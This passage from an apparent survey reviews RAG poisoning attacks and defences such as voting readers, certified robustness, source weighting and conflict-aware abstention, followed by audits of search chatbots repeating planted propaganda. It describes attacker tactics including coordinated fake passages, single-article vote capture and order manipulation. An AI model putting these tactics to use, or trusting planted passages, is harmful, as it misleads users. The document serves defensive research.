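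where the bracket counts 1 when two answers are the same and 0 otherwise.

On NQ-1500, with the dense retriever DPR, voting improved exact match (EM) for all three kinds of deliberate pollution:

| Fake text | EM without voting | EM with voting | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting articles | 30.07 | 33.33 | 11% |
| Altered passages | 27.33 | 30.67 | 12% |
| Restatements | 23.67 | 29.00 | 23% |

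A warning in the prompt that some passages might be misleading did less, changing EM by between −7% and +8%.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from voting. The voting system used five groups of ten passages. The paper labels its baseline a fusion-in-decoder (FiD) reader with 50 passages, but the baseline scores match those it reports elsewhere for GPT-3.5 with ten passages. If that is the real baseline, the voting system also had five times as many passages, and some of the gain may come from answers that the first ten lacked. The voting system's EM on the clean corpus would help settle this, but the comparison covers only polluted corpora.

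Even if the gains are taken at face value, voting recovered only 34% to 46% of what GPT-3.5 had lost from its score of 37.13 on the clean corpus. The computation required also rises in proportion to the number of passages.

### Searching again with different questions

More votes don't help if they all come from the same edited page. Weller and colleagues therefore looked for passages in other articles, on the assumption that an attacker who edits one page about a fact will miss some of the others. Barack Obama's birthplace, for example, should also appear on the page about his mother. Their method has four steps:

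1. A language model writes about ten new questions that should lead to the same answer.
2. The retriever fetches 100 passages for each new question.
3. The reader answers the original question from each set of passages, and the system counts how many passages in the set contain that answer. It treats the answer as reliable if there are more than five.
4. If the answer from the original passages is reliable, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the reliable answers from the new sets.

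The new questions need not be exact paraphrases. For example, from a question about the year Picasso died, one new question asks how old he was when he died. The answer is different, but the new question may well lead to a page that gives the year. Almost all the new questions retrieved at least 20 passages that the original had not, and many retrieved 100 entirely new ones.

The largest gain was on *TriviaQA*, when the researchers poisoned every article behind the original hundred passages. FiD alone answered 13.8% of the questions correctly, and the new method raised this to 33.2%. On *Natural Questions*, the gain was at most about 14 points. The method beat a plain majority vote over the new questions at every level of poisoning. Both the voting and the newly retrieved passages mattered. In one comparison with a single poisoned article, the exact match score was 65.1 with the new passages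 and 55.9 with the original ones.

These percentages cover only questions that the reader answered correctly before the attack. Most of those questions are about well-known people and places, and Weller and colleagues expect the method to work less well for subjects that few articles mention.

The simulated attacker was also fairly easy to avoid, because it altered the pages that the original question had retrieved, and a new search could find others. But a planted passage written to match the topic may turn up in the new search too. In *DenialRAG*, rewording the question before retrieval lowered the denial's attack success rate (ASR) on Mistral-7B only from 89% to 78%. Counting repeated answers has another weakness, because an attacker could make a false answer look reliable by getting it into six of the original passages.

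### A guarantee against any poisoned passage

Attackers can adapt to a defence, so good results against known attacks may not last. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed a voting reader called RobustRAG and proved that some of its answers would survive any attack of a given size. The attacker in their proof knows the model, the question and the defence, and can write anything in the poisoned passages and place them anywhere in the list.

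The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker adds one, which pushes out the passage in last place and leaves the other nine unchanged. If five of those nine vote for the leading answer and three for the next, one extra vote cannot change the winner. If the leader has only four votes and the next answer still has three, the attacker can force a tie. In general, the winner is guaranteed to stay the same only if its lead among the untouched passages exceeds the number of poisoned ones.

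Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG's keyword version extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards those found in few answers. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, not the passages. A second version combines the answers as the model writes them. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns after reading each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, so a poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

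Xiang and colleagues used the top ten results from Google Search for 100 questions from each collection. The table gives accuracy for the keyword version, or for a plain majority vote on the multiple-choice questions. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of questions that the system is certain to answer correctly whatever one added passage contains:

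| Questions and model | Ordinary reader, clean | Voting reader, clean | Voting reader, guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, Llama 2 | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, Llama 2 | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| *Natural Questions*, Llama 2 | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
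| *Natural Questions*, GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

An ordinary reader has a guaranteed accuracy of zero. Voting barely lowered Llama 2's accuracy on clean questions, but it lowered GPT-3.5's by nine points on the short-answer news questions. With Mistral-7B, the voting system took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as an ordinary reader. It makes ten calls to the model instead of one, but each call is short.

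The guarantee is a lower limit on accuracy, and actual attacks did less damage than it allows. On *Natural Questions*, Mistral-7B with keyword voting had a guaranteed accuracy of 26%. Against a false passage of the kind Zou and colleagues use, it answered 64% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 12%. The ordinary reader gave the attacker's answer to 37%.

The guarantee describes how the system performs on a test collection. An operator cannot check it for a live question, because the calculation needs the clean passages and the correct answer.

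The guarantee is also weaker against an attacker who edits existing passages, since an edit can remove any correct vote, not just the one in last place. For Mistral-7B, guaranteed accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 71% to 59%. On *Natural Questions*, it fell from 29% to 13% for the version that adds up probabilities.

### More passages help when the number of poisoned ones is fixed

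When Xiang and colleagues raised the context size from 2 to 20 passages, one of them poisoned, clean accuracy and guaranteed accuracy both improved, though the gains were smaller after ten. People had hoped for the same result with an ordinary reader. But the test kept the number of poisoned passages at one, so it doesn't account for the possibility that retrieving more passages brings in more poisoned ones.

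With ten passages retrieved, the guarantee fell steadily as more of them were poisoned. It was still above 50% on multiple-choice questions with three poisoned passages, but fell to zero on the short-answer news questions with five. Xiang and colleagues regard this as unavoidable because, if a system cannot trust its memory and useful clean passages don't outnumber the poisoned ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

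The keyword version has another limit that retrieving more passages does not remove. In its default setting for short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers given or in three of them, whichever is fewer. One poisoned passage cannot meet this threshold once six passages have produced answers, and two cannot once eleven have, but three always can, however many passages the system retrieves. The model then chooses from an alphabetical list of the remaining keywords, without vote counts. An operator could raise the threshold, but this would remove more correct keywords.

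Larger groups involve a similar trade-off. With Mistral-7B on the short-answer news questions, adding up probabilities from single passages lowered accuracy without poisoning by seven points. Groups of three removed that loss, but ten passages then produce only four votes, and one poisoned passage can spoil its whole group's vote. Guaranteed accuracy fell as the groups grew.

### RobustRAG against newer attacks

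*DenialRAG* provides a 2026 test of RobustRAG on six models, with one poisoned passage among the five retrieved. The table compares it with three other defences against the denial, the kind of passage that names the correct answer and explains it away. The figures are ASR on *Natural Questions*:

| Model | No defence | Sceptical instruction | Filtering out suspect passages | Checking against the model's own knowledge | Voting (RobustRAG) |
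| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 86% | 53% | 77% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 50% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 46% | 48% | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 18% | 41% | 68% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 19% | 36% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 28% | 26% | 62% | 8% |

Voting kept ASR at 18% or lower on all six models and was the best defence for all but GPT-5.2, which did better when it checked the passages against its own knowledge. Filtering lowered ASR by 33 to 38 points on every model, while the other two defences worked well for some models and hardly at all for others.

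Voting also nearly eliminated the differences between attacks. With Mistral-7B on *Natural Questions*, the five kinds of poisoned passage succeeded on 50% to 89% of questions without a defence and 16% to 20% with voting. We would expect this if an elaborate passage works mainly by discrediting the others, since it cannot do that when the model reads them separately.

Voting was much less effective on HotpotQA, where it reduced the denial's ASR on Llama 3.1 8B only from 89% to 42%. Averaged over the six models, the denial's ASR without a defence was about 78% on both question sets. Voting reduced it to 14% on Natural Questions but only to 31% on HotpotQA. With voting, all five attacks had their highest ASR on HotpotQA for every model.

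*DenialRAG* does not report accuracy under the defences, so some of the fall in ASR could come from refusals or other wrong answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) includes accuracy in its goal, which is to reach the lowest ASR that keeps accuracy above a chosen minimum. Its method puts a proven limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text.

Voting was far less effective in another recent test. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a single poisoned passage succeeded on 43% of questions in Natural Questions, 39% in HotpotQA and 20% in MS-MARCO against a defence built on RobustRAG's design. The claimed update succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions in the same test, compared with 6% to 20% in *DenialRAG*, depending on the model. The two papers may have used different models, settings or scoring rules, and neither set of figures will necessarily carry over to another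 system.

### Many fakes, single sources and combined facts

An attacker who can plant many passages can outvote the correct ones. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that fills all ten places in the list of retrieved passages, leaving no correct votes. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a defence with several layers, therefore has the stated condition that poisoned passages must be a minority.

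Retrieving more passages would help against exactly ten fakes if the passages after them were clean and stated the answer. The system would need eleven correct votes to outvote the ten fakes. On *Natural Questions*, where about one passage in six contains the answer, that could mean retrieving more than sixty passages, and the attacker can respond by planting more fakes.

*GuardRAG* (2026) tries to detect poisoned passages by looking for signs of coordination. It retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, groups the rest into clusters with similar meanings, and discards clusters that look suspicious. Its weakness is the opposite of voting's, because it may miss an attack when too few poisoned passages reach the list to form a clear pattern. It can also discard genuine passages that agree closely with one another, which are the ones a vote depends on.

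Voting is a weak defense for facts stated in only one passage, because one correct vote can at best tie with the vote from a single fake. An internal policy or the details of a recent event may have only one reliable source, and retrieving more passages cannot supply others that don't exist. Retrieving more may even do harm without an attack. RobustRAG's default setting discards a keyword that appears in only one answer once six passages have produced answers, so a few more mistaken answers from irrelevant passages could eliminate the only correct one.

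Three passages from the same article get three votes, so an attacker can control all three by editing that one article. Giving each article or website one vote would prevent this, but an attacker with several websites would still have several votes.

Some questions also need facts from more than one passage. To answer where a film's director was born, a reader may need one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Neither passage answers the question alone, so the reader should abstain on both. The only vote would then come from a poisoned passage that states a false birthplace for the film's director. Many HotpotQA questions are like this, which probably explains much of the poor result there.

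When a question needs two passages, grouping helps only if both are in the same group. If the two fall at random places in a list of ten, they have an 11% chance of being in the same group of two and a 44% chance of being in the same group of five. But groups of five leave only two votes, so one poisoned passage can force a tie. Retrieving twenty passages instead of ten lowers the chance for groups of two to about 5%. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones and voting on each.

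### Votes weighted by reliability

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) has the model answer separately from each source, then weights each answer by an estimate of how often its source is right. A reliable source can then outvote several doubtful ones, which could preserve a correct answer that only one good source states. If all the estimates are equal, the method becomes an ordinary majority vote.

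Estimates of a source's trustworthiness are hard to get. Fact-checking by people is slow and expensive, and *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (2022) notes that the decision maker usually doesn't know how trustworthy a source is. A wrong estimate can help the attacker, since a false passage on a trusted site gets extra weight.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a fixed weight for each type of source instead of estimating one. It assigns 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.75 to established news, 0.50 to blogs and 0.40 to user-generated text, and describes these values as assumptions for health information. The system retrieves three times as many passages as it needs, multiplies each one's similarity score by its weight, and keeps the passages with the highest results.

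Su and colleagues' *Chicago Fire* example shows how weighting passages by source could help. The planted passage had a similarity score of 1.406, and the best clean one had 1.216. If the planted passage came from a blog and the clean one from an established news site, their weighted scores would be 0.70 and 0.91, and the clean passage would rank higher. If both came from the same kind of source, the planted passage would still rank higher. The larger pool of passages is useful here because the system discards most of it before the model reads anything.

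*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another, favoring those that the search engine ranks highly or marks as reliable. For long lists, it repeats the process on weighted samples and combines the results. Under certain assumptions, it proves limits on what an attacker can do. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignored rank, reasoning that attackers can manipulate it. Which choice is better depends on how hard it is to push a false page to the top of the search results.

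*RAGSentinel* (2026) also filters passages by whether they fit the consensus. With one poisoned passage and Mistral-7B, its ASR stayed low as the context grew from 8 passages to 18. As in Xiang and colleagues' test, the number of poisoned passages did not grow with the context.

### Reporting a conflict instead of choosing a winner

A close vote is itself useful information. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, built a system that measures disagreement and uses it to decide whether to answer, explain the conflict or abstain. A small language model reads each passage and scores how much evidence it gives for each possible answer. With M possible answers and evidence eⱼ for answer j, the passage's belief in that answer and its remaining uncertainty are

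$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{M + \sum_i e_i}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{M + \sum_i e_i}.$$

Suppose one passage gives 1995 as the year of the Buffalo Bills' last division win and another gives 1936, each with an evidence score of 8. Each score becomes a belief of 0.8 in that passage's date and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict between the two beliefs is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A standard way of combining them removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which leaves an uncertainty of only 0.11. Hossain and colleagues' method can instead add all the conflict to the uncertainty, for a total of 0.68, which is a good reason for the system not to choose a date.

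A second passage supporting 1995 should make the answer clearer, but its effect can depend on the order in which the system combines the passages. If the system combines them one at a time and counts all the conflict as uncertainty at each step, the final uncertainty is 0.26 when the passage supporting 1936 comes second and 0.78 when it comes last. An attacker who can influence the order might therefore be able to make the system abstain.

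Hossain and colleagues tested their system on conflicting sources but did not plant poisoned passages. On ambiguous questions from a collection called CRAG, they estimate that it gave unsupported answers 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an earlier system that checks the quality of its retrieved passages. It resolved 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for the earlier system. They also warn that retrieving more passages can bring in more contradictions as well as more correct sources. A system that abstains when its sources disagree could therefore give fewer false answers when it retrieves more passages, but also answer fewer questions overall.

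## Observations of search assistants in public use

Web-searching chatbots and the AI summaries above search results draw on pages that anyone can publish. Outsiders can only ask these assistants questions and study the answers and citations. They can't set the context size or see which passages an assistant retrieves.

### How often search results disagree

Search results often conflict even when nobody has poisoned them. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. Paid annotators read the short extracts Google displays and noted which answer each gave. About a quarter of the questions had extracts supporting at least two different answers, and a tenth had at least three.

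The figure of a quarter is approximate because only one annotator judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether the extracts conflicted was moderate.

Three language models then answered the 813 test questions from the extracts. Exact match (EM) was lower when the extracts conflicted:

| Model | EM, no conflict | EM, conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1 | 42.5 |
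| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 35.8 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Conflict may not explain the whole gap. Questions beginning with "how" produced conflicts about twice as often as those beginning with "who", and they may be harder even without a conflict.

At least half of the extracts supported the same answer in only 29% of these conflicts, so following the majority would not have settled most of them. Telling the models to follow the majority raised EM by about two points for Claude and Phi-3 and lowered it by two for GPT-4o mini, a difference of four or five questions each. Keeping only results from trusted sources didn't help either.

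For dilution, this means that some of the unpoisoned pages in a larger context will support wrong answers of their own.

### A propaganda network and ten chatbots

The best-known case of suspected poisoning on the open web is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

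NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request intended to produce misinformation. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), 34% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine.

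NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, and its report contains no replies from the companies.

About 151 answers (34%) repeated a false claim, but it is unclear how many of them drew on the network's pages. Only 56 of all the answers linked to a Pravda article that made one of these claims, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of those may still have drawn on the network, since two of the chatbots never cite sources.

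### Deliberate seeding or missing sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested another explanation. A data void is a topic that reputable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever else exists. They reasoned that the network's sites should appear in answers on all kinds of topics if it had successfully seeded chatbots with its claims, but mainly on obscure topics if data voids were responsible.

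In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Three about widely covered claims | 96 | 0 |
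| Five about narrow claims made in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

One widely covered claim was that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. A narrow one was that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

The pattern fits the data-void explanation, but the evidence is weaker than 416 answers might suggest. All 34 citations came from five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. The other five questions from NewsGuard's audit and the narrow set produced none. The researchers also used the kind of question to infer how well each topic was covered, rather than counting the competing pages.

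Most of the 21 false answers did not cite a Pravda site. Gemini, which never cited one, gave about 14 of them. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Another 30 cited the network without endorsing the claim, though ten of those presented it as a subject of conflicting reports.

NewsGuard's 34% and the 5% here come from different methods, so the gap doesn't mean that chatbots had improved. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, included requests designed to get around safeguards, and counted an answer as false if it repeated the false claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions.

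Lawfare argues that seeding and data voids can also work together, because a campaign can fill a gap that reputable sources have left. In the weighted-support model, if no retrieved passage contains the correct answer and the question-answering model has no relevant parametric knowledge, the false answer has all the support at any context size. This is true whether the attacker chose the gap or found it by luck.

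### A contest that never happened

Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, tested the extreme case in 2026 by inventing a topic on which no correct source could exist. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing the results of a supposed contest in South Dakota.

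After one site published a claim about an invented hot-dog-eating contest, ChatGPT and Gemini presented the supposed winner as an accomplished hot-dog eater, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. The article also notes that hardly anyone had searched for the topic. This was a demonstration, so it provides no success rate. Retrieving more passages would not have helped, because no page could give the true winner of an invented contest. The assistant would have needed to doubt a claim that appeared on only one site.

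In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim was fabricated, but The Decoder reports that six of the chatbots repeated it and that Perplexity cited social media posts as credible sources for it.

### Before and after a fact-check

When fact-checkers respond to a new falsehood, more correct sources become available about the same claim. In late October 2026, a video probably altered with AI baselessly accused James Talarico, a candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the claim when NewsGuard tested them. According to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which summarises a Japan Times report, the same tools cited professional fact-checkers once the video had been widely debunked. Microsoft said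 that reliable information was lacking at first and that Copilot later labelled the claim as fabricated.

This is what the weighted-support hypothesis predicts, and it agrees with the controlled tests in which adding correct documents reduced an attack's success. But a company can also correct an answer directly, and an outsider would see an improvement in either case. After NPR showed Microsoft some failed queries in an earlier test, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them.

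New fact-checks do not always correct search assistants' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it wrote about them. By contrast, UTS (2025) describes a small retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's Pravda audit and linked to fact-checkers.

Part of the difficulty may be finding the right evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which the best-performing system's fact-checking score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, out of 1, when researchers supplied selected evidence.

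### Chatbots, summaries and ordinary search

NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test in July 2026, using 15 false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They asked six chatbots about each claim, once neutrally and once as if it were true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

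The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, which counted as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries failed most often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims they addressed, while Bing's failed on most. The same companies produce these summaries and the ordinary search results, so how a product selects and uses pages seems to matter, as well as what the web contains.

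Google disagreed with the method. It said many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were unlike normal use. Microsoft said its answers were based on search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources.

Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or reliable sources may have been scarce on the same topics. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Anthropic said it designs Claude to give accurate information and to note when sources conflict.

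### When a correct source is available but the answer is wrong

Researchers working for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven chatbots and search tools before the American elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Official sources give the rules and deadlines for voting, so these questions test whether an assistant finds and uses a correct page.

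Claude was wrong or outdated on about a third of these questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through a programming interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said that it had compared the two and found similar results.

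Nobody is known to have planted the wrong deadlines, so these errors are not evidence of how well the assistants resist poisoning. They do show that an assistant can answer incorrectly even when a correct page exists on the web.

The language of the question can also limit which sources an assistant finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that many chatbots answered 94% to 96% of factual questions about same-day news correctly, but did worse in Hindi. It attributes the weaker Hindi results to retrieval, not to the models' ability. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that trustworthy material was often limited or absent for Icelandic questions before a referendum.

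The cases differ in what they measured, so the rows below are a guide to the pattern and not a ranking:

| Case | Correct sources | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented hot-dog contest | None | ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claim |
| Narrow claims in Pravda stories | Probably few | 20 of 160 answers cited Pravda sites |
| Widely covered claims about Ukraine | Many | None of 96 answers cited Pravda sites |
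| Talarico video, at first | Few | Three tools repeated the accusation |
| Talarico video, after fact-checks | Several | The same tools cited fact-checkers |
| Voting rules | Official pages | 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated |

False claims were most effective where little or nothing contradicted them. Publishing correct pages is therefore likely to protect an assistant more than retrieving extra pages that don't address the claim, provided the search finds the correct pages.

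### Unknown context sizes and changing systems

None of these tests varied the context size, and an assistant's citations do not show how large it was. Google told NPR that its AI Overviews may run several related searches and combine the results. The chatbots tested by Alyukov and colleagues decided whether to search. A false answer could therefore have come from one passage, from many, or from what the model learned in training.

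A cited page may not be the source of the answer. According to a paper described by NPR, the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. For this reason, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures the credibility of an assistant's sources separately from whether they support its statements.

Ranking and filtering are also hard to observe. If an assistant rejects a false claim, its search may have missed the planted page, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have received it but relied on other evidence. Dilution by other passages could have protected the answer only in the last case.

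Changes between tests are also hard to interpret. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time. NewsGuard (2025) reported a rate of 35% a month later, up from 18% a year earlier. The rate was just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The claims and the set of chatbots varied, so these differences do not measure changes in any one system's safety.

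Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise in false claims over the year to August 2025 to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero to 46%; NewsGuard did not explain why. Web access may have exposed chatbots to more false pages, but a chatbot that stops declining questions will also make more errors with the same pages.

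Chatbots' answers to the same question can vary from day to day. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that several models, asked when England had last won a major football trophy, gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Because answers vary this much, a few collected before and after a fact-check, as in the Talarico case, cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new sources.
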